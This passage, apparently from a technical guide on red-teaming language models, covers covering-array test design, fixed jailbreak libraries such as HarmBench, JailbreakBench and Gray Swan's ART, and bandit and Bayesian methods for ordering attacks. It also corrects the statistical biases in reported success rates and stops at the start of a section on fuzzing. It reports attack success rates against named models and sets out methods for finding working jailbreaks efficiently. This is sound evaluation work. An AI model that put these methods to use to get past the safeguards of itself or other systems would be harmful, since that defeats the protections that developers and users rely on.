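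In one case, a model answered correctly when either the image was slightly blurred or a few characters in the question were wrong, but with both changes its answer went from "Black" to "Brown". To isolate such failures, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change. Qwen2.5-VL failed 28.7% of these questions in at least one version with combined changes, and Qwen3-VL failed 25.8%, although they failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the individual trials with combined changes.

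They then worked out how many of the affected questions a tester would have found with 25 joint trials per question.

| How the tester picks 25 trials | Found, Qwen2.5-VL | Found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In order of past failures on other models | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays beat random selection but still missed 47% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 43% for Qwen3-VL. By these figures, about 16% of the questions that passed an array would fail elsewhere in the grid for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 13% would for Qwen3-VL. Testing the strongest changes first did better than the best of the 64 arrays. Running all 100 versions with image and text changes of equal strength still missed about a fifth of the affected questions.

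Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when Wan and Wang reran the failures on the two Qwen models, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 failures, each of which determined a question's status on its own, and upheld between 80% and 89% of them, depending on how strictly they settled disputed answers. The arrays would probably miss failures in the same way in attacks on a chatbot, but the percentages don't apply there, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and nobody was attacking them.

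### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

Wan and Wang built their arrays from four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. The two largest factors have five levels each, so 25 trials cover every pair of levels from any two factors. But a failure that occurs only with slight blur and moderate character errors depends on specific levels of all four factors, and a pairwise array may not include that combination.

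A tester could instead treat "slight blur" as one level of a single image factor with 20 levels, and do the same for the text. The same failure would then involve only two factors, so any pairwise array would include it. Such an array needs all 20 × 20 = 400 trials in the grid. "Full pairwise coverage" can therefore mean 25 trials or 400 on the same grid.

The red team has the same freedom. If it merges technique and language into one factor with 200 levels, covering all pairs takes at least 2,000 trials, and it gets every triple of technique, language and category as part of the bargain. If it splits its 20 techniques into 4 families with 5 variants each, the minimum falls to 100, but the array no longer has to include every technique with every goal category. A coverage figure means little without the list of factors and levels behind it. (It also refers only to inputs, whereas some fuzzing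 tools measure coverage of activity inside the model.)

An array guarantees nothing about factors that the team left out. Suppose the target fails only when a request comes at the end of a very long document. If length isn't a factor and every test is short, the target could pass all 40,000 combinations. In M3-Test, when two of the five kinds of change were left out on each side, even a complete grid of the remaining three exposed, on average, less than three fifths of the questions that the full grid did.

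Wording is the factor teams are most likely to leave out, because they can't list its levels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the instructions given to a safety judge along two planned factors. Changing the structure of the instructions moved the share of responses marked harmful from 10.7% to 13.6%, but rewording them without changing their meaning could move it by more than 20 percentage points. If attacks are similarly sensitive to wording, a single wording is a weak test of a combination.

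Finally, a pair in an array counts as covered after a single trial. If a technique works on a goal category 30% of the time, one trial will miss it 70% of the time. The 200-trial array tries each technique on each category only once, so the team would expect to find three out of ten such weaknesses. Pairs of factors with fewer values get more trials. Each category meets each language twice, which cuts the chance of a miss to 49%, and each shape meets each channel about ten times, which cuts it to 3%. To detect a 30% weakness with 95% probability, the team needs nine trials of the pair. Doing this for all 200 pairs of technique and category would take 1,800 trials, nine times the budget.

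## Running a fixed library of known attacks

A covering array determines which combinations to test, but someone still has to write the attacks. Using a fixed library of existing attacks takes the least work. Some libraries contain only goals, and the team supplies the techniques. Others contain techniques as runnable code, or complete attacks with their final wording. A library of 20 techniques, each run once on the same 10 phishing goals, would use 200 trials.

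### Choosing the goals

Two benchmarks from 2024 became the usual standards for jailbreak research. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote goals by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed goals that people often have good reasons to pursue, such as writing encryption functions, because few developers would want a model to refuse those. They also wanted goals where a model helps more than a search engine does. One author found that a short Google search was enough for half of a sample of 20 goals from AdvBench, an older set, but for none of the 20 HarmBench goals that came with their own background text.

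The finished set has 510 goals, 100 for developing methods and 410 for testing them. Nobody may tune an attack or a defence on the test goals, but those goals are public, so the rule depends on developers' honesty.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose 100 harmful goals in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 themselves and took 45 from earlier sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, so a developer who has trained a model on those sets has already trained it on part of this one. Each harmful goal has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so testers can detect a target that refuses everything. They also published an archive of attack prompts with the models' responses, and suggested that developers could use it to train defences.

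### Turning published attacks into code

New techniques usually appear as research papers, with or without code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into programs that run in a single framework. They had official code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight. One agent wrote a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third compared the two line by line and sent the program back if anything was missing or different. This took 28 minutes per attack on average.

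They then ran each attack under the conditions of its original paper, as far as they could match them. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points. If an attack came out more than 10 points too low, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. No agent did this for attacks that came out too high, which partly explains why the average was so close to the published rates.

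Finally, a manual comparison of four attacks with their official code found small differences in settings but no change to how the attacks worked.

The eight attacks rebuilt from papers alone averaged more than four points below their published success rates, while the 22 rebuilt with the official code averaged about two points above. In a separate test of five attacks, adding the official code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. A library attack may therefore fail because it is a poor copy rather than because the target is strong. The team should first check that each attack still works on a model it is known to beat.

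### Selecting from 1.8 million attempts

People can also write the attacks in a competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

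The organisers turned these successes into a benchmark called ART. They first applied a stricter judge model, because some entries had met the rules only technically. One participant, for example, "made" an agent speak French, which its instructions prohibited, by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. The organisers then sampled up to five attacks for each pair of scenario and model. That allows at most 44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840 attacks, and the benchmark has 4,700, so nearly every pair has all five. Without the cap, the easiest models to break would have dominated the benchmark.

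They tested the attacks on 19 models, including some, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, that had not been in the competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. The attacks also transferred well to the models from outside the competition, which are a fairer test because, for each of the other models, the benchmark included attacks that had already worked on it. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred best, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

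### What a fixed library is good for

The main advantage is that two targets face identical attacks, which makes comparing them more precise. Suppose 20 of 200 library attacks work on the old version of the chatbot and 12 work on the new one. If each version had faced a separate random sample of attacks, this difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors. But if the 12 are all among the original 20, then eight attacks stopped working and none started. If the two versions were equally robust, the chance of all eight changes going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1%.

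This holds only if the team runs the attacks afresh on both versions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks from a later Gray Swan competition on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed the second time. If the team used the old successes as the baseline, a new version would seem to have improved even if nothing had changed. The other settings must also stay fixed, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted response length alone could change measured success rates by up to 30%.

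Libraries are also cheap to run. Running the ART attacks on other models cost about $1,000, whereas the competition's prizes totaled $171,800. And outsiders can audit a published library by reading every goal and rerunning every attack.

Ranking the attacks in a large library by past success saves trials, but *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that these rankings become less reliable under a new defence.

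### Why new targets tend to look too safe

Running a fixed library of attacks gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, but that bound usually gets weaker as the library ages, partly because developers can train on published items. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that training against open prompts, or optimising against an open judge, raises a safety score without making the model more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark can no longer compare two versions of a system if only one was trained on it.

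Some evidence for this comes from guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best guard model scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. Training on the public prompts can't explain the whole gap, because the new prompts hid the harm in context and were harder to recognise. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that an attack detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but zero on the JailbreakBench goals. However, those goals are plain harmful requests, which a detector built for injected instructions might miss anyway.

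A more controlled experiment suggests that training on published goals also brings real improvement. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak robustness, trained two older models on HarmBench. Attack success fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on a new dataset. Newer models were still far more robust than either, so the study concludes that recent gains come mainly from better safety training, not leaked benchmarks.

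Training against one technique seems to carry over less well to others. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to resist GCG, the attack that optimises a string of added text. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more robust models of the time. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, such as those in which a second model rewrites the request. Together, these results suggest that a library is most misleading when the developer has trained against its techniques, even if the goals are new.

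Attacks also become less effective as models change. TAP, a 2023 attack that uses a second model to rewrite requests, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, TAP and five others never succeeded, yet a newer attack succeeded 94% of the time. An attack's age only roughly predicts whether it will still work, since one of the six failures dated from June 2025 and an attack from 2024 succeeded 78% of the time. Even a recent library can be far weaker than attacks written for the target. In a test by the US AI Safety Institute, tailoring the attacks raised the success rate on an agent from 11% to 81%.

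Near-duplicates give some techniques more weight than the team intended. Suppose 60 of 200 attacks are variants of one template that works half the time, and the other 140 are distinct and each work 10% of the time. The expected success rate is (30 + 14) / 200 = 22%. If the developer blocks the template, the rate drops to 7%, although 140 of the 141 distinct attacks work as well as before. If the template were counted once, the rate would drop only from 10.3% to 9.9%. Duplicates can also make a target look less safe if the repeated template works on it, but developers have the most reason to block the templates that everyone uses.

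After removing exact copies, Dziemian and colleagues still found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that covered 21 of their 41 scenarios and nine models.

Curators also bias a library by keeping attacks that worked on earlier models. The benchmark from this later competition has 2,679 attacks, and only 44 came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested. Those attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

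Opus failed on 2.5% of the whole benchmark, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of these were among the 44 attacks that had worked on it before. Without those 44, its failure rate would have been at most 45 / 2,635, or 1.7%. An equally robust new model would probably look safer than Opus because the benchmark would contain no attacks written for it.

Whether 2.5% is too low depends on what it is meant to estimate. Participants in the competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Opus, so a benchmark made of proven attacks overstates how often an ordinary attempt works. But it understates what a skilled attacker could do with time to work on the new model.

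### Goals that are not harmful

Errors in the goals can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Chao and colleagues found that many existing datasets contained goals that no model could fulfil, which lower the success rate of any attack. Harmless goals raise it, because a target that sensibly answers them appears to have failed.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "Political Activities" requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The requests were meant to test whether models would break OpenAI's policy on political campaigning and related activities. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model was able or willing to do something, such as help build a lobbying system, without asking it to do it. If a target refused the one clear violation and answered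 the other nine, the attack success rate would be 90%.

Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite the explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading. They found similar problems among the requests about adult content, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time without a jailbreak, and rates that high should have prompted someone to read the requests.

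### Keeping a library useful

A team can watch for several signs that its library needs repair.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Published items succeed much less often than private ones from the same pool | The developer trained on the published items | Base the result on the private items |
| Most attacks fail on every current model, but newly published ones work | The techniques are out of date | Add new techniques and retire old ones |
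| A few templates account for most of the successes | Near-duplicates | Group similar attacks and count each group once |
| Almost all the attacks come from successes against weak models | Biased selection | Add attacks that beat robust models |
| Plain requests often succeed | Harmless goals, or a target with few safeguards | Have people check the goals against the policy |
| Every target fails on nearly every goal | Too many tries per goal to tell targets apart | Also report the rate for fewer tries |

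Comparing published with private items works only if the two sets are equally difficult. The team should write one pool of items and randomly choose half to publish. It could then run 100 trials on each half. If 5 trials succeed on the published half and 15 on the private half, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Private attacks can still reach the companies whose models are being tested. Dziemian and colleagues withhold most of their attack texts from the public, but they gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help it improve them. The company may therefore have trained its next model on the attacks most relevant to it. Running a private attack through a company's servers also exposes it, so the team should agree with the company in advance that it won't keep the prompts or train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak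 Benchmark v1.0* publishes its methods, categories and results, but restricts material that would help an attacker to independent reviewers, who get controlled access.

The team should record each attack's date, its source, the first model it beat and everyone who has seen the attack. Reviewing the library every three months would match the schedule Dziemian and colleagues plan for new competitions. If an attack has failed on every current target in two consecutive reviews, the team can move it to a separate set run only before major releases, in case an old weakness returns. The main success rate should exclude results from that set.

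Results are no longer comparable with earlier ones after new attacks are added, so the team should run both the old and the new library on the same target whenever the library changes. If 4% of attacks succeed with the old library and 12% with the new one, the eight-point rise comes from the library, and the team shouldn't report it as a decline in the target's safety.

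## Choosing which library attacks to try first

Running a library of 30 attacks on 100 goals takes 3,000 trials. A team limited to five tries per goal will run at most 500 of them, so it must choose which attacks to try first. Starting with the attacks that have worked best before usually finds more failures, but the measured success rate then depends on the order of the attacks as well as on the target.

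### Five tries from a library of thirty

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures how much the order of attacks matters. It uses the 30 published attacks that Fang and colleagues turned into code and the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench. For each goal, the evaluator runs attacks in a chosen order until one succeeds or five have failed, so the main measure is Success@5.

The targets are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 behind three defences, one at a time. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's response, which can expose a disguised intent. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a model that screens requests and responses.

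The simplest of the four ordering policies sorts the attacks by their past success rate on 50 other goals and uses that order for every new goal. Measuring those rates takes 30 × 50 = 1,500 trials, three times the maximum number in the test itself, so this policy takes little work only for a team that already has the data.

Another policy has GPT-4o rank all 30 attacks after reading the goal, the past rates, and descriptions of the target and how each attack works. Its instructions are to give priority to how well each attack matches the goal and target, use past rates as supporting evidence, and try not to put near-duplicates at the top of the list.

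Thompson sampling ignores the language model. It starts from the past rates and revises them as results come in.

The combined policy uses all three kinds of information. It gives 30 points to the language model's first choice, 29 to its second and so on, then adds

log((1 + successes) / (1 + failures)),

counted over the earlier goals. An attack with 3 successes and 15 failures loses 1.4 points, or roughly one place in the order. Over 100 goals no attack can gain or lose more than 4.6 points this way, so the language model's ranking carries most of the weight.

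### One update of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method for *multi-armed bandit* problems, which are named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. With each pull, the gambler must choose between learning about a new machine and playing the best one found so far. Here the machines, or arms, are attacks.

The method keeps a probability distribution over each attack's true success rate. It uses the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α / (α + β) and gets narrower as the two numbers grow. For an attack with past success rate p, the paper sets

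α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

The past record therefore counts as five trials, no matter how many were actually run. An attack with a past success rate of 0.6 starts at Beta(4, 3), which has a mean of 57%.

Before each goal, the policy draws one random value from every attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by those values. Afterwards it adds 1 to α for each attack that succeeded and 1 to β for each that failed. Untried attacks keep their old values. If the attack in the example fails on three goals, its distribution becomes Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 40%. An untried attack with a past success rate of 0.4 is now slightly ahead, because its distribution is Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 43%. The random draws still rank the first attack higher nearly half the time, so three unlucky failures don't rule it out.

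### What the order changed

The table gives the results on GPT-5.2. Each cell shows the percentage of goals on which the first try worked, then the percentage on which at least one of the five tries worked.

| Defence | Past rates | Past rates and language model | Thompson sampling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
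| SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

Without a defence, ordering attacks by their past success rates is hard to beat. The language model's ranking achieved two more goals out of 100 within five tries, which could be chance. Thompson sampling did worse than the past-rate order on the first try (86.2% against 92% on DeepSeek, and 49.8% against 59% on Gemma), because it sometimes tries attacks that look weaker.

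A defence can make the past rates misleading. Under LlamaGuard, the attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the strongest. Trying attacks in order of their past rates reached 19% after three tries and was still at 19% after five. The combined policy reached 34.6% with the same library.

Which attacks are tried first affects how good the defence looks. When attacks were tried in past-rate order, adding LlamaGuard cut Success@5 from 77% to 19%, a drop of 58 points. With the combined policy, the drop was 45 points. A team that kept its old order would have credited LlamaGuard with 13 points that came from trying the wrong attacks.

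The researchers also took the past rates away from every policy, which left the first one with a random order. These are the Success@5 figures without a defence:

| Target | Past-rate order | Random order | Language model only | Feedback only | Language model and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 83% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 74% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 19% | 55% | 64% | 61% |

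The same 30 attacks on GPT-5.2 gave 77% in one order and 19% in another. A report with only the 19% figure would have made GPT-5.2 look about four times as robust as one with only the 77% figure.

The 19% is probably the result of one particular shuffle. The paper doesn't report how many random orders it used, but it probably used a single order for all 100 goals. On DeepSeek, the random order succeeded on 15% of goals after one try and 72% after three. If each goal had its own random order, the first, second and third attacks would be equally strong on average, so three tries could succeed on at most about three times as many goals as one try, or about 45%. The larger increase would make sense if a weak attack happened to come first for every goal and a strong one came second or third.

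A single shuffle can be very unlucky. If 6 of the 30 attacks work well on GPT-5.2, about 30% of random orders have none of them in the first five. The gap between 77% and a typical random order may therefore be much smaller than 58 points. Averaging over many shuffles would have settled this with little extra work, since the researchers also report the results of all 30 attacks on each goal.

The adaptive policies depend on luck too, because early results affect later choices. Across five orderings of the goals, Thompson sampling's Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target and defence. The combined policy's Success@5 varied by no more than 2 points.

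The language model also uses tokens (units of text) to rank the attacks. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, the ranking used about 11,900 tokens per goal, while the attacks themselves used about 3,500 in past-rate order and 2,400 under the combined policy. Caching lowers the cost of ranking, since about 90% of the ranking model's input was the same from goal to goal.

### Learning on one set of goals and testing on another

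In a larger experiment with far more feedback, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, let bandit algorithms choose among 70 known attacks on 15 open-weight models. The researchers trained the algorithms on about 9,000 goals, then froze them and tested them on 1,239 new goals. With one try per goal, Thompson sampling gave a 37% gain in success rate over picking attacks at random.

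Some of the gain came from finding attacks that a general ranking would have missed. An attack that averaged about 73% across the models scored only 6% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling reached 49%.

A simpler plan is to run all 70 attacks on a small first batch of goals and keep the best one. With as many trials as the bandit used, the batch could hold about 129 goals. To show how badly this plan can fail, Shukla and colleagues deliberately ordered the goals so that the first batch favoured a weak attack on Llama-3.1-70B. The chosen attack then worked on 5.1% of the new goals, while Thompson sampling, given the goals in the same order, reached 67.2%. A random batch would rarely be this misleading, but a team that starts with all its fraud goals and moves on to weapons later has an uneven first batch. Shuffling the goals first would avoid that.

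Even a reliable ranking by success rate can put less informative attacks first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test meant to tell an acceptable system from a risky one. Suppose two attack campaigns each succeed against 90% of risky systems, but the first succeeds against 10% of acceptable systems and the second against 85%. The first campaign is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a risky one, while the second is only 1.5 times as likely. A failure of the first is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is acceptable. A team that wants to compare versions of its chatbot should likewise keep some attacks whose results differ between versions, even if others succeed more often.

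### Selecting from combinations too numerous to list

Keeping a separate record for each attack works for 30 or 70 attacks, but not for the 40,000 combinations in the running example, because nearly all of them would still be untried after 200 trials. The selector has to use results from similar attacks, either by grouping attacks or by predicting success from their features.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks into ten styles, such as role play or slang, and prepares a separate attacker model for each. These models write a new prompt for every goal, so the number of possible attacks is unlimited, but the bandit has only ten arms.

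They tried two bandit rules. The ε-greedy rule picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the style with the highest total:

observed success rate + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number spent on that style. After 100 trials, a style that has worked on 30% of 40 tries gets 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. One that has failed on all of its 5 tries gets 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so UCB tries it again.

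On GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of goals with one try and 93.3% with ten. The ε-greedy rule did better with one try (36.6%) and worse with ten (85.6%). These figures are inflated because the scoring counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.

Most of the success may come from the attacker models. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a bandit to untrained attackers raised one-try success from 38.5% to 50.9%. With trained attackers, it rose only from 55.8% to 58.7%, a gain of three goals out of 104.

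Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but this calls for caution because the choices in their own results depended on the selection rule. On GPT-4o, the ε-greedy rule chose slang 46% of the time, which would make slang the main weakness, while UCB chose it 7% of the time and favoured historical scenarios. Each rule's choices partly reflect how it explores, and a greedy rule can settle on a style that succeeded early by chance. A team that wants to know which style is strongest should give each style the same number of fresh trials.

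Predicting success from features is an older idea. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a million possible inputs but could make only 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot now long outdated. They turned each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicted the score of every untested input, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the inputs already tested.

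Bayesian optimisation uses both the prediction and the margin of error to choose the next input. A common rule is to maximise the expected improvement,

EI = E[max(f − f⁺, 0)],

where f is the unknown score of the candidate and f⁺ is the score to beat. In this study scores ran from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as a failure of the chatbot. Suppose the score to beat is 0. One candidate has a predicted score of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their expected improvements are about 0.008 and 0.053, so the second is the better bet, although its predicted score is lower. Lee and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for similarity to failures they had already found.

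Random selection from the pool produced offensive responses on 0.8% of queries, or about 160 in all. Bayesian optimisation raised that to 10.3%, or about 2,060. When the method could also replace words in the inputs, the rate reached 39.1%. An automated classifier did all the scoring. Because the method favours inputs with high scores, including those the classifier scores too highly, some of the increase may come from the classifier's mistakes.

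Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) worked with a much larger space in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They started from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics collected from the internet. Combining a request with one tactic gives 672 million possible instructions for an attacker model, and combining it with two gives more than 8 trillion.

There are too many combinations to score them all before each trial, so the method draws 500 at random. A small neural network predicts how well each would work and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then draws a random value for each combination from its predicted range, as in Thompson sampling, and runs the combination with the highest value. After the trial, the network updates its predictions for that combination and similar ones. With one tactic, the network has only about 2,200 parameters, so it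 can learn from relatively few trials.

They ran 10,000 trials on Llama-3-70B with each of three selectors:

| Selector | Success rate | Successes | Different requests among the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 876 | 864 |
| Adaptive, more exploration | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Adaptive, less exploration | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 |

The selector that explored least had five times as many successes as random choice but reached only 22% more different requests, and its successful attacks were more alike. Its 45% success rate measures how well it could exploit the weak areas it had found. The 8.8% success rate from random combinations is a better estimate of how widespread such areas are.

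The network's learning partly transferred to other models. After training on the much smaller Mistral-7B, the less exploratory selector succeeded on 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further learning. A team could therefore explore on a cheap model and run fewer trials on the expensive one.

Zymet and colleagues also tested 400 HarmBench goals on Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 tries per goal. They succeeded on 93.4% of the goals, compared with 67.2% for the best rival result they quote. However, they also used 10,000 training trials, and allowing 150 tries per goal creates more chances for the judge to mistake a failure for a success. A team with a budget of 200 tries would do better to choose among a few groups of attacks, as *Red-Bandit* does.

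### Why the winner looks stronger than it is

Suppose a team gives 20 attacks 10 trials each and reports the success rate of the best one. Suppose also that the attacks are equally strong and each truly succeeds 10% of the time. A given attack will show three or more successes in 10 trials with probability 7.0%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.930²⁰ = 77%.

On average, the best-scoring attack will show a success rate of 30%, three times its true rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also invalidates the usual confidence intervals for the winner.

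The inflation grows with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of trials for each. If the team tried 200 attacks once each, and each had a true success rate of 10%, about 20 of them would show a success rate of 100%. With 20 such attacks and 100 trials each, the best would show about 16%, but that takes 2,000 trials. The inflation is also smaller when one attack is much stronger than the rest, because the strongest attack will then usually have the highest measured rate.

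Bandits add a bias in the other direction. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the team tries it once, then a second time only if the first try succeeds. Half the time the record shows 0%, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 100%. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an attack with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true rate, while one with an unlucky start keeps its low average.

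Stopping at the first success pushes the rate up again. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that if the true rate is μ, the average observed rate is then

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ).

For a true rate of 10%, that comes to about 26%. They prove more generally that favouring successful arms during sampling biases each arm's average downwards, while stopping on good results and choosing the best arm both bias it upwards. A red team that runs a bandit, stops when something works and reports the best attack has done all three. The net bias can be upward or downward, though they prove that for one well-known bandit algorithm the chosen arm's average is biased upwards.

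Running more trials removes the downward bias only slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB and found that the bias matters most when several arms are tied for best. Such ties are likely in a library with many near-duplicates. With ties, the bias is comparable to the standard error, and the ratio of the two shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of trials. Going from 200 trials to 20,000 would reduce that ratio by about a quarter. More exploration reduces it faster but produces fewer successes.

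### Getting a usable rate from adaptive trials

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of trials and measure its success rate with another. In the example, the team could run 8 trials with each of the 20 attacks and the remaining 40 with the winner. If every attack has a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate from those 40 trials will average 10%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The final figure must exclude the winner's first 8 trials. To learn how well the attack works on goals in general, the team should also run the 40 new trials on goals that weren't used to choose the winner.

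Fresh trials can't show that the team picked the best attack in the library. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates error in the chosen option's estimate from regret, which is how far that option falls short of the best one available. The team may accurately measure a 10% success rate for its chosen attack while another attack works 20% of the time. The fresh result is a fair estimate for the chosen attack but only a lower bound for the strongest one. If the team has no trials left for a fresh test, the correction by Zrnic and Fithian gives a valid confidence interval for the chosen attack's success rate from the original data.

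The team can also set aside part of the budget for attacks chosen at random. If 50 of the 200 trials use random combinations of attack and goal, they give an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the true rate is 10%. If attacks near the bottom of the ranking succeed in the random trials while those at the top keep failing, the past success rates no longer apply and the ranking is outdated.

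A third option is to correct the adaptive trials by weighting them. If the team records the probability q with which it chose each attack, it can estimate the average success rate over all N attacks as

(1/n) × Σ y / (N × q),

where n is the number of trials and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Say that one of 20 attacks works 60% of the time and the others 5%, so the true average is 7.75%. If the selector picks the strong attack half the time and otherwise picks among the rest at random, the raw success rate is 32.5% on average. In the formula, each trial of the strong attack gets a weight of 0.1 and each trial of another attack a weight of 1.9. The expected result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.9 = 7.75%, as it should be.

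Weighting only works if every attack has some chance of selection at every step. Wang and colleagues note that Thompson sampling meets this requirement but UCB does not, because it always picks the attack with the highest total. If an attack's chance of selection is very small, a single success can get an enormous weight. If the selector picks uniformly at random in 10% of trials, each of 20 attacks has at least a 0.5% chance and no weight exceeds 10. When testing of a goal stops at the first success, weighting only the first try on each goal is easiest, since later tries happen only after a failure.

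The same principle can reduce the number of trials needed when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a model's responses instead of to attacks, by sampling from a different distribution and reweighting the results. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate of harm as 10,000 ordinary ones.

Even with these corrections, the 200 trials of a bandit run are not independent, because each choice depends on earlier outcomes. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one replication. A team that wants to know how much its adaptive result depends on luck should therefore repeat the whole run with the goals in a new order and report the spread of the results.

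## Fuzzing guided by coverage measures

A selector that learns from successful attacks learns little when nearly every attack fails. Fuzzing, a software testing method, can use another signal: whether an input made the system do something no earlier input did.

### How coverage guides a fuzzer

Fuzzing dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues proposed testing programs with random inputs. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, describe the usual steps:

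1. The tester collects some starting inputs, called seeds, in a pool.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed from the pool.
3. It mutates the seed, for instance by changing a few characters.
4. It runs the program on the mutant. If the program crashes or takes a new path through its code, the mutant joins the pool.

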